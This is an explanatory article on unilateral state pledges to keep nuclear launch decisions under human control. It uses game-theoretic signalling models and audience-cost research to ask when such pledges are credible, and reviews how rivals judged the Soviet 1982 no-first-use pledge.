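# Unilateral pledges of restraint by states on military and advanced AI

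## What a unilateral restraint pledge is

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters it was the first time the two countries had made that statement (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024).

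A military planner on either side learns from such a sentence that the other government was willing to publish it under its president's name. The planner cannot tell from it which machines the promise covers, how much a person must do before the control counts as human, or whether anyone on the other side rewrote an order or cancelled a contract because of it, and has no inspector to send. If the other government always meant to keep people in charge of its missiles for its own reasons, the sentence may be true and still add little to what the planner already believed.

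A unilateral restraint pledge is a state's public statement that it will not do, build or permit something, made without a treaty and without requiring the same of others. Such pledges are older than AI, and the best known is the no-first-use pledge, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. With AI, the usual promise is that no machine will decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Governments mostly phrase this as a commitment to keep human control, which is a restraint because it rules out leaving the decision to a machine. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, all five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises have affirmed the principle in some form, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements.

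### Pledges, joint statements, votes and treaties

In the simplest case, a government makes a pledge only for itself. In June 2022, the United Kingdom promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. It encouraged other nuclear powers to do the same, but did not make its promise conditional on theirs.

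In a joint statement, several governments endorse a single text. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did this in 2022, in a working paper for the NPT's review conference that committed them to human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Parallel statements can resemble joint ones, but each government writes and publishes its own version, and the versions can differ. The Lima line is closer to this kind. Beijing published its account a day after Washington's, and *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) quotes it as using the verb "stressed" rather than "affirmed". Sometimes the public gets less than two official accounts. When Donald Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions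 that use AI, the news came from a television interview with the US treasury secretary, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A political declaration open for endorsement differs in that one state drafts it and others sign up. The United States launched such a text on military AI in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. Some content was dropped to achieve this wide appeal. Su and colleagues note that the preliminary version of February 2023 contained the promise of human control over nuclear use, but Washington removed it before the launch because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".

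A state's vote at the United Nations is a position on somebody else's text, so reading it as a pledge can mislead. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, three years after promising something very similar in their own words. Russia also voted against it, and none of the nuclear-weapon states voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies.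 A government can oppose the resolution without wanting machines to launch missiles. The Assembly's demand covered whole command and communications systems, whereas the Lima line covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear power may also not want a majority of states without nuclear weapons to set terms for its arsenal. The Assembly also asked for pledges, taking note of the Lima line and urging "other similar explicit declarations".

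In a treaty, each party accepts obligations in return for the others' doing the same. The text usually sets rules for leaving and sometimes provides for inspection. States have concluded no treaty on AI in nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The latest round of UN talks on them ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). For now, a state that wants to commit itself on these matters mostly has to do so through a pledge of its own.

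A unilateral pledge can have legal force. The International Law Commission (2006), the UN body of jurists that develops and codifies international law, set out when a unilateral declaration binds the state that makes it. The state must make the declaration publicly and show a will to be bound. The speaker must have the authority to bind the state, as heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do by virtue of their office. The declaration can be spoken or written, but its terms must be clear and specific, and if the scope of the obligation is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. Once bound, the state may not revoke the declaration arbitrarily, and whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the declaration. The Commission took much of this from the International Court of Justice's 1974 judgments on French nuclear testing, which held France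 to its public statements that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

By that standard the Lima line looks weak. The two presidents had the authority, but affirming a need falls short of undertaking an obligation, and "human control" is not a specific term. The nearest precedent in the Commission's commentary also counts against it. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council gave assurances to the Conference on Disarmament about not using nuclear weapons against states that had none. Those states doubted that the assurances were binding, and the Commission remarked in a footnote that the content of the statements supported their doubts.

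The boundaries between these forms are loose, and a statement agreed between two leaders can work as a pair of unilateral pledges. The Lima sentence does not make either country's restraint conditional on the other's, so each government can keep or drop its own pledge independently. In May 2026 the Trump administration restated the American position in different words, in a national report to the NPT review conference that did not need China's signature. Joint statements between leaders, unlike treaties, therefore belong in the same class as promises that a state makes by itself.

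### What a state declares and what it prepares to do

Declaratory policy is what a state says it will do with its weapons, and operational policy is what its plans, forces and orders prepare it to do. *In Search of Superiority*, the historian Njolstad's (1994) study of American nuclear policy in the Cold War, divides operational policy into acquisition, employment and deployment policy. Acquisition policy covers which weapons a state develops and buys, employment policy covers how it targets them and plans their use, and deployment policy covers where and in what posture it keeps them. A state can change all of these policies together or change one without the others.

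In the 1960s, the United States' declared nuclear policy differed from its war plans. From 1964 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, based deterrence on what he called assured destruction, the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry even in the worst circumstances. But the war plans stayed essentially the same between 1962 and 1968, and did not change fundamentally until 1974–75. In 1968 only 7 per cent of American intercontinental missiles targeted cities and non-military industry, although the declared policy suggested that most did.

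Njolstad does not conclude that the new doctrine was only talk. Strictly speaking, there was no contradiction, since a small part of the arsenal was enough to do the damage McNamara described. Procurement also changed. By 1967–68 the number of strategic weapons had stopped growing, and McNamara had cancelled a warhead vehicle designed to destroy hardened military targets. A Soviet analyst would have found the speeches a fairly good guide to procurement but a very poor guide to targeting. A declared policy can match some parts of a state's behaviour and not others, so it is useful to ask which parts it matches.

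A state's practice could also diverge from its promise of human control over nuclear launch, even if its declared policy does not change. Its defence ministry can buy warning software that its officers do not understand, write procedures that leave the duty officer a minute to question the output, or connect an experimental system during a crisis. Outsiders see very little of this.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

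Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state monitors its nuclear weapons, orders their use and releases them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) says that the weapons must work when the leadership authorises their use, and that nobody must be able to launch them by accident or without authority. In the United States, NC3 is a patchwork of, by some estimates, 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which have to keep working during and after an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists their tasks as sensing and assessing events, helping decision-makers plan and confer, and carrying the president's orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's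 *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a Pentagon programme, still under way, to replace many of these systems. Such a programme is an obvious opportunity to introduce new software.

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a study for the European Leadership Network, describes where AI could enter the system, beginning with early warning. At this stage, radar, infrared and sonar sensors detect a possible attack, raise the alarm and characterise the threat, and a model could mistake a natural phenomenon for a missile. Data-fusion software then combines feeds from military and civilian sensors into one picture faster than analysts could. Decision-support tools may then suggest courses of action and offer targeting options to the leadership. Finally, communication links carry orders to the forces. AI might choose the best communication path or defend the network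 against intrusion, and Russian experts have discussed semi-automatic transmission of launch orders. A fault in software that picks a communication path matters much less than one in software that advises a president.

During the Cold War, both superpowers automated parts of launch planning, missile targeting and early warning, partly to give officials more time to deliberate. After false alarms, both concluded that people had to check the data and make the launch decision themselves. They generally thought automated command was viable only if the human decision-makers were physically incapacitated. Those systems followed explicit rules. Deep learning, which underlies today's leading models, produces systems whose reasoning is much harder to trace, and Saltini treats the two as different risks. The distinction matters when drafting a pledge to keep "AI" out of nuclear command. The nuclear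 powers have already broken such a pledge if "AI" includes rule-based automation, but it might restrict them very little if the term means only the newest language models.

Three common phrases describe the person's role. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person has chosen and authorised the action. A human is on the loop if the system can act without needing approval, but a person supervises and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system runs with no person involved. The US Department of Defense adopted an official definition of the first phrase in 2012, under which the weapon must require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets".

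That definition fits a drone or a missile battery better than it fits a nuclear decision, which is a chain of judgements by many people about whether an attack is real, how large it is and what to do about it. A president may be in the loop at the last step but rely on earlier judgements that a model made and nobody checked. Saltini warns that genuine control could become unrealistic if the system has more information than the people overseeing it or works too fast for them to intervene. Her evidence on how people behave with such tools is suggestive at best, because it comes from two tabletop exercises with experts from the five recognised nuclear powers. Many participants went back to traditional systems in a crisis. Others accepted the machine's advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger participants seemed more willing to trust it. Governments have not settled what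 the phrase requires either. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions of how AI may be used in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

### The questions for a drafter or a judge

Anyone writing such a pledge, or deciding how much weight to give a rival's, needs answers to the following questions. The later answers depend on the earlier ones.

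1. Can a statement carry information at all if it costs nothing to make and its breach brings no built-in penalty, which game theorists call cheap talk?
2. How did rivals judge earlier promises of this type, above all the Soviet and Chinese pledges of no first use?
3. What did earlier renunciations of nuclear, biological and space weapons achieve, and did other states follow?
4. What have states already said about AI, first in nuclear forces and then in autonomous weapons and other uses?
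5. Is it better to declare restraint or to keep strategic ambiguity, that is, to leave rivals deliberately unsure of what the state would do or has built?
6. What should the state renounce, if it is willing to go beyond nuclear launch?
7. Which words should it use, and what would each qualifier still allow?
8. What can it add so that a breach would cost it something, whether through inspection, law or audience costs, the price a leader pays at home or abroad for publicly going back on a commitment?
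9. How will the rival government actually read the result, given what it already believes about the state that made the promise?

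## How to test whether a costless pledge carries information

An analyst who reads a rival's pledge already has some estimate of whether that government intends to restrain itself, say a probability of 0.6. She also thinks that a government with that intention would publish a pledge nine times in ten, and would otherwise keep quiet on its lawyers' advice or out of inertia. She still needs to know how often a government without that intention would publish the same words.

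Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these numbers. If r is the probability that a restrained government pledges and u the probability that an unrestrained one does, then:

chance of restraint, given a pledge = 0.6r / (0.6r + 0.4u)

If both kinds of government pledge with probability 0.9, the probability that a pledging government is restrained is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. This is the same as before the pledge, so the analyst has learned nothing from it, whatever its wording. If unrestrained governments pledge with probability 0.3 instead, the result rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 0.82. Declining to pledge is then informative too, since the probability that a silent government is restrained falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28), or about 0.18.

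The same pledge can therefore carry no information from one government and a good deal from another. An analyst cannot tell which from the wording alone, so she has to ask what a government that was not exercising restraint would lose by publishing it.

### What an unrestrained government would do

An unrestrained government, for this purpose, is one that would gain by doing what the pledge forbids. Its choice depends on four quantities:

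- b, what it gains if others believe the pledge, such as a smaller arms build-up by the rival;
- g, what it gains from the forbidden act;
- d, the chance that others discover a breach;
- c, the price it pays if they do.

The term c covers only the loss that the promise adds. A rival that discovers an automated launch system may take countermeasures even if nobody promised not to build one, so the loss from those countermeasures belongs in g.

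A government that acts without having pledged restraint gains g. One that pledges and keeps its word gains b. If it pledges and then acts anyway, it gains both but loses c with probability d, so its expected gain is b + g − dc. Breaking a pledge is therefore better than acting without one when b is larger than dc, and better than keeping the pledge when g is larger than dc.

The outcome depends on which of b, g and dc is smallest. When dc is smallest, unrestrained governments pledge and cheat, so the pledge is worthless. When b is smallest, they prefer to stay silent and act, so a pledge identifies a restrained government. When g is smallest, unrestrained governments pledge and keep their word. Because both kinds of government then pledge, the analyst can't tell from a pledge what a government would like to do, but she can still count on its restraint. A planner who cares more about conduct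 than motives should value a binding pledge as highly as an informative one.

The table works three cases with b = 3 and c = 10. The units are arbitrary, since only the comparisons matter.

| Case | g | d | dc | Stay silent and act | Pledge and break | Pledge and keep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong temptation, breach easy to see | 5 | 0.8 | 8 | **5** | 0 | 3 | Pledge informs |
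| Strong temptation, breach hard to see | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | **7** | 3 | Pledge is worthless |
| Weak temptation, breach easy to see | 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | −3 | **3** | Pledge binds |

When the temptation to cheat is strong, an unrestrained government does better by staying silent than by pledging and cheating once d, the chance of discovery, passes 0.3. A pledge can thus carry information even if most breaches would go unnoticed, provided that discovery would hurt the government enough. The government's choice depends on its own estimate of d, which the analyst has to guess. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an unrestrained rival expects to get away with a breach (d = 0.1) and a two-in-three chance that it expects exposure (d = 0.8). In the first case it pledges with probability 0.9, the same as a restrained government, and in the second it stays silent. Its overall probability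 of pledging is therefore 0.3, the figure used to calculate the earlier posterior of 0.82.

This arithmetic is an illustration in the spirit of Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), a study of how leaders convince other states of what they care about. It is much simpler than his model, in particular because it holds b fixed. In practice, a rival who sees that nobody could detect a breach will give little in return for the pledge, which lowers b. As b falls, some unrestrained governments stop making false pledges.

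Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), show where this kind of adjustment can settle in a game about threats. A defender gives way only if she thinks the challenger is at least 80 per cent likely to fight. Weak challengers bluff just often enough to bring her belief to that level. If 60 per cent of challengers are strong, the weak ones bluff 37.5 per cent of the time. Threats then carry some information, although some bluffs succeed. Real pledges are probably partly informative more often than they are fully informative or completely uninformative.

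A government may also have no temptation to break its pledge, with g at or below zero. It then keeps its word whatever d and c are, so the pledge is believable but probably adds little to what the analyst already knows. If she already put the chance of restraint at 0.95, a pledge that unrestrained governments make only a third as often as restrained ones raises her estimate to 0.98. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launch may be of this type, since both Cold War superpowers chose human control for their own reasons. The same governments may be far more tempted to let software filter warnings of an attack, so a rival would learn more from a promise not to do that, if anyone could check it.

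### When plain words are enough

The argument so far has relied on dc, the expected penalty. Cheap talk has no built-in penalty, but economists, beginning with Crawford and Sobel (1982), have shown that it can still convey information. According to Trager's summary of this literature in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), costless messages can be more precise when the interests of speaker and listener are closer, and they convey nothing when the two players' interests are wholly opposed.

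He gives the example of an employer with a well-paid job for an experienced applicant and a badly paid one for a novice. If the employer cannot check anyone's record, every applicant will claim experience. But if the well-paid job is flying an aeroplane and the other is serving drinks on it, a novice has a good reason to tell the truth, because if the employer believed his lie, he would have to fly the plane.

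In their 1996 survey of cheap talk, Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a statement. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, wants to do what it said. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two states would each rather disarm together than arm alone. "We will not arm" is then self-committing, because a state that expects the other to disarm prefers to disarm too. But it may not be self-signalling, because a state that has decided to arm out of distrust would also like its rival to disarm, and would say the same thing. Most pledges of restraint have this weakness, since almost any government gains if its rival relaxes.

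Hostile statements, by contrast, can carry information because they are risky to make. In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Bismarck's government replied, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was private and Germany put no money or troops behind it, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Trager explains this by the damage the message could do to Germany's relations with Russia. An alarmed neighbour may arm, seek new allies or strike first, and a government that cared little about Austria would not have run that risk.

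Bismarck's statement had a negative b, meaning that being believed left him worse off. A pledge of restraint usually has a positive b. The state gains from being believed, which makes the pledge less credible. One exception concerns nuclear command. A government can try to make a threat credible by giving up control over its own response, so that it cannot back down. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, lists this among the ways of tying one's hands and cites recent work on automated nuclear systems. A government that relied on such a threat would lose leverage if its rivals believed a promise of human control, so it would prefer not to make one even if nobody could ever detect a breach. The promise is therefore evidence that a government is not using automation to make its threats credible. But a government that wants automation for speed, and would rather keep it secret,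 can make the same promise without losing leverage.

A statement can also be more credible when making it means giving something up on another issue. At Vienna in 1961, Kennedy told Khrushchev that they were not now talking about Laos, to convince him that the United States would not give way over Berlin. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010) models a state that makes demands on two issues. In its numerical example, for each issue, the target of the demands thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other side would fight over it. If the other side says that it would fight over the first issue but not the second, the target becomes certain about the first, because the speaker has given up any hope of a concession on the second. If it says that it would fight over both, the target's estimate of the chance that this is true rises only from 36 to 69 per cent, because a state that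 would fight over neither says the same.

By analogy, a government that renounces one military use of AI and openly reserves another may be easier to believe than one that renounces everything. The analogy is imperfect. Yoder argues that states in a known dispute want their opponents to know which issues they care about most, so that they get concessions on those issues. But states trying to seem harmless have reason to disguise their priorities. In the 1930s, for example, Germany presented its aggression as a campaign to reunite ethnic Germans, an aim the Allies could tolerate more easily than wider expansion. A reader of a selective pledge should therefore ask whether the government has renounced something its rival fears or only something it never planned to build.

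### Four ways to attach a cost

A government whose word alone is not enough can attach a cost to its pledge. Fearon distinguished two ways to do this. Tying hands means making it costly to go back on a commitment later, mainly through audience costs. Sinking costs means incurring a cost when the signal is sent, for example by mobilising troops, whatever happens afterwards. In the test, tying hands raises c. Sinking costs adds a cost to making the pledge, which conveys information only if it deters unrestrained governments more than restrained ones.

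Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this distinction combines two questions, namely when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does next. Separating them gives four mechanisms, which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have since applied to AI.

| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on what it does next? | Example from a crisis or an alliance |
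|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | When it sends the signal | No | Building a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | No | Guarding and maintaining that base |
| Tied-hands costs | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly threatening war and losing support after backing down |
| Reducible costs | When it sends the signal | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Building civilian shelters, which pay off if it carries out its threat to fight |

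Real signals combine these types of cost. When Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he warned of months of sacrifice, which would be an installment cost, and evacuated the families of personnel at Guantanamo, which was a reducible cost. A government can stop paying installment costs, so a promise to fund something for ten years may itself need backing.

Quek tested all four types of cost in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Respondents read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more credible than a costless one only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

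The experiments concerned threats, and the respondents were not intelligence analysts. If the pattern carries over to pledges, a pledge will not persuade observers when breaking it would be only slightly embarrassing. The experiments' wording also made it certain that X would pay if it did not carry out its threat, which in effect set d, the chance of discovery, at 1. A penalty of 10 with a one-in-ten chance of discovery has an expected value of 1, which is lower than the cost that failed to persuade Quek's respondents.

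Unlike sinking costs, tying hands lets a government that means to keep its word accept an enormous penalty for breaking it, because it never expects to incur that penalty. A government that means to cheat cannot easily copy this. Fearon found that leaders in his model do better on average by tying their hands, despite a greater risk of war, and that they never bluff with either type of signal. He found the absence of bluffing puzzling, because real leaders sometimes bluff.

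A signal that lowers the sender's payoff can reduce the risk of war even if it doesn't reduce bluffing. In one version of Slantchev's game, sending the signal takes 11 units from a weak challenger's payoff and victory adds only 10, so weak challengers never send it. In another version, it takes 7 units, and weak challengers bluff as often as they did when the signal was free. But the defender resists with probability 0.15 instead of 0.5, which cuts the risk of war by about 70 per cent.

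### Why reassurance is harder than resolve

Nearly all of this work began with threats, but a pledge of restraint is meant to convince a rival that the speaker's aims are compatible with the rival's. Yoder argues that such reassurance is systematically harder, partly because a rising state's incentives may change as it grows stronger.

Yoder's main reason is that strong signals of peacefulness are risky for honest governments. A state that buys weapons to show resolve also gains the weapons, whereas a state that gives up weapons to show it is peaceful has fewer to protect it from its rival and third parties. Peaceful states therefore hesitate to send the strongest signals and settle for weak ones, which hostile states can imitate. Yoder finds few examples in the literature of a reassuring signal that has no downside for an honest sender. Even a leader who publicly embraces pacifism, and so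 makes aggression embarrassing, limits how the country can respond to another state's aggression.

A promise to keep nuclear launch under human control partly avoids this problem. A government that considers automated launch dangerous gives up little by renouncing it, and it keeps its missiles. The promise comes unusually close to the signal that Yoder finds missing, one that requires no sacrifice from an honest government but a large one from a dishonest government. But it requires no such sacrifice from a dishonest government unless others can detect a breach and are willing to punish it.

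### Do publics punish leaders who go back on their word?

The leader's own public is usually expected to do the punishing. In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that leaders who escalate a crisis in public and then retreat are punished at home, in addition to losing whatever they concede. Adversaries who know this should take such threats seriously, especially from democracies, where voters can remove the leader. This punishment is hard to observe because leaders who would be punished severely avoid retreating after a public escalation.

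Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by using survey experiments. Respondents read that a country had invaded its neighbour. Some learned that the American president had stayed out from the start, and others that he had threatened to intervene and then done nothing. The empty threat lowered his approval by about 16 percentage points. The drop grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens. Of the respondents who explained their disapproval, 72 per cent objected to the president "saying one thing and doing another".

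Later researchers have qualified the finding without overturning it. Almost all of these experiments compare a leader who threatens and backs down with one who never threatened. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a blog post, criticises this comparison as biased towards finding audience costs. The leaders differ in whether they made a threat as well as in consistency, and some respondents may dislike the threat itself. According to the same post, Americans disapproved of leaders who backed down whatever country they led, which is odd if people punish bluffing to protect their own country's reputation.

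Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, raised a different objection, that Tomz had not measured how much support a leader loses by fighting. A leader who would lose more support by fighting than by retreating has not really tied his hands. They ran two large survey experiments that recorded approval after every outcome, including war. Judging a pledge requires the same kind of comparison. The leader's expected loss from a breach must exceed either b, so that cheats prefer to stay silent, or g, so that they prefer to keep their word.

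Sceptics doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for cases in which audience costs shaped events and found hardly any. They looked most closely at cases that should have suited the theory, including Suez in 1956, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis. Leaders mostly avoided threats clear enough to trap them. Publics cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it was consistent, and they cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened did not reason about the other side's voters as the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

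Defenders of the theory reply that a strong deterrent leaves little evidence, because leaders who would be punished heavily for backing down seldom bluff. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that researchers can observe what happens to them. Their argument seems stronger for anyone drafting a pledge. They point out that surveys tell respondents outright that a commitment was broken, while in real politics the government gets to describe events. A leader can say that the rival's action was not covered or that circumstances have changed, and vague wording makes both easier. The Reagan administration dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

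### Audience costs in autocracies

Whether autocrats face audience costs matters a great deal when the other party to a pledge is China or Russia. Fearon expected democracies to generate higher audience costs, but Weeks argued in 2008 that most types of autocracy can generate costs as high as those in democracies. An autocrat may fear the generals and secret-police chiefs who, in Slantchev's account, decide his fate, even if he does not fear voters. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, find that a division by regime type is too coarse, because a free press, the rules for appointing and removing the leader, and a history of rivalry with the other state all affect the size of the costs.

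For a signal to work, the rival also has to believe the costs are real. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this on 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Respondents imagined that a foreign country wanted a United States base removed from a neighbouring state. In some versions its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in others he made no threat. Respondents judged whether the leader's own people would approve of his conduct.

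Respondents expected an empty threat to cut the leader's approval by 27.1 percentage points if the country was a democracy and by 30.0 if it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Threats also made military action seem more likely by almost the same amount, 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship. Takei and colleagues also cite experiments in China and Russia that found audience costs among citizens.

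These results weaken the claim that only democracies can tie their hands, and they run against Snyder and Borghard's view that adversaries overlook audience costs. But the survey asked Americans directly about the foreign leader's public, and a government under pressure may never think to consider that public. An autocrat's inner circle will also punish a broken promise only if it hears about the breach and objects to it, and generals who wanted an automated system are unlikely to object.

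### Broken promises of restraint

All the experiments above concern leaders who threaten force and do nothing. A leader who breaks a restraint pledge instead promises not to act and then acts. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) came closest to testing this. In the summer of 2014 they gave 2,226 Americans a version of Tomz's scenario, in which the president either threatened to intervene or said that the United States would stay out, and then either sent troops or did not. To isolate the effect of inconsistency, they compared leaders who took the same action but had said different things beforehand.

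| What the president did | Consistent leader's approval | Inconsistent leader's approval | Inconsistent leader who cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent no troops | 51% (had promised to stay out) | 29% (had threatened to act) | 65% |
| Sent troops | 53% (had threatened to act) | 41% (had promised to stay out) | 51% |

The president lost 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out, compared with 22 for making an empty threat. The 12-point loss almost disappeared if he said that new information had shown intervention to be in the national interest and that military experts agreed. A government that wanted to escape a pledge on AI could use the same excuse by saying that intelligence had revealed a rival's programme.

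Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have heard the promise as "we will stay out for now", and so did not see going in later as a flat contradiction. They did not test more explicit wording. If they are right, a pledge that states its duration and conditions would leave the leader more exposed to public disapproval for breaking it.

Even the 12-point penalty may not exist. Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. They again found a penalty for empty threats, but none for a leader who went to war after promising to stay out. They suggest that the effect may depend on the period or the context. With one positive result and one failure to reproduce it, the size of the penalty is uncertain, and neither study gives much reason to assume it is large.

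The scenario also differs from a pledge to a rival because the president's statement addressed the American public at least as much as the invader, and it concerned a crisis already under way. Yoder argues that experiments of this kind simulate an acute confrontation rather than a long effort to persuade another state of one's peaceful aims. He doubts that a hawkish public would punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to an adversary, and hawkish publics are common. Some voters might well reward the leader for it. Voters also couldn't react to a secret change to a command system until somebody exposed it.

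In the worked example, with b = 3, g = 5 and an 80 per cent chance of discovery, c has to exceed 3.75 before unrestrained governments prefer silence to a false pledge. If home audiences supply little of c and it is only 2, the expected penalty is 1.6, which is less than b, so the pledge carries no information even though others would probably catch the breach.

Allies might make up part of the difference, because a government that breaks its word to a rival gives its allies reason to doubt its word to them. According to Yoder, this requires allies whose displeasure matters to the government and who can leave or harm it in another way, such as by acquiring their own nuclear weapons. Allies who depend on it entirely for their defence cannot make that threat. The allies must also disapprove of the breach, and those who fear the same rival may be content with it.

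## How rivals judged Soviet and Chinese no-first-use pledges

A government that broke a no-first-use pledge could not hide it, but the pledge would add almost nothing to its punishment, because the victim would retaliate whether or not there had been a pledge. The rivals of the Soviet Union, China and India therefore looked at those countries' weapons, exercises and war plans to decide whether to believe their pledges. Documents and testimony that emerged after 1990 make it possible to check how well the Soviet Union's rivals judged.

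### The Soviet pledge of 1982

On 15 June 1982, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko read the UN General Assembly a message from Leonid Brezhnev. *Message from L.I. Brezhnev* (1982) committed the Soviet Union "not to be the first to use nuclear weapons", effective immediately. By the International Law Commission's standard, this was a strong declaration, far stronger than the Lima line, because a head of state made it publicly, in clear terms, and without waiting for anyone to reciprocate. Brezhnev kept some flexibility by adding that the Soviet Union would "naturally continue to take into account how the other nuclear Powers act".

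NATO kept the option of using nuclear weapons first. Under flexible response, the strategy it adopted in 1967, the alliance would meet an attack at whatever level the attacker chose but could still escalate, as US Secretary of State Alexander Haig explained in *Address by Secretary of State Haig*. Within days of the Soviet pledge, Haig gave Gromyko the reason for this policy, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said the Soviet side had about twice as many forward divisions and aircraft in Europe as the West, three times as many tanks and four times as much artillery. The West had never tried to match those forces and relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference.

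Under a mutual pledge, NATO would thus have given up its main response to a tank offensive, while Moscow would have given up very little. Harold Jacobson, a political scientist, told The Michigan Daily (1982), a student newspaper, that Washington would probably see the policy as "restraining to us, but not to them". NATO governments had reason to reject the invitation even if they thought Brezhnev was sincere.

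Many doubted the Soviet pledge. Haig told Gromyko that slogans meant little beside actions, and listed Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan and the new SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe. Four years after the pledge, the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986) described a Soviet military doctrine "preeminently concerned with first use", on the theory that whoever delivered the first massed strike might win the war. Another CIA report, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92*, was less sure what would happen in practice. According to that estimate, as a large nuclear war came closer, Soviet leaders would face a hard choice between striking as their doctrine advised and holding back in the hope of sparing their own country.

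### What the files and the planners revealed

East German military files, which became available after unification, gave the sceptics plenty of evidence. Heuser (1993), in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, found that the alliance's exercises had long rehearsed an offensive meant to reach the Channel in a few days. A German defence ministry report on the same archive concluded that officers trained to use tactical nuclear weapons to break through NATO's defences. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, Soviet forces "went first in just about every nuclear exercise that they conducted".

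Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, objected that the German ministry had confused an unprovoked first strike with pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is already preparing to fire. Heuser's findings support him on the facts, since NATO always began to prepare for nuclear use before the Warsaw Pact did in the exercises. General Makhmut Gareev, who oversaw Soviet training from 1974 to 1988, told Hines that his forces were forbidden to practise starting a nuclear exchange and that they rehearsed nuclear combat because they expected NATO to start one. That expectation was reasonable, because in exercises held by NATO's forces in Germany, where Hines had served, the allies routinely fell back to the Rhine within days and then turned to nuclear weapons.

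The distinction shows that Soviet planners did not want an unprovoked nuclear war, but not that they meant to keep the pledge. A state that fires first because it believes its enemy is about to fire has still used nuclear weapons first, and the belief may be mistaken. Brezhnev's message made no exception for pre-emption.

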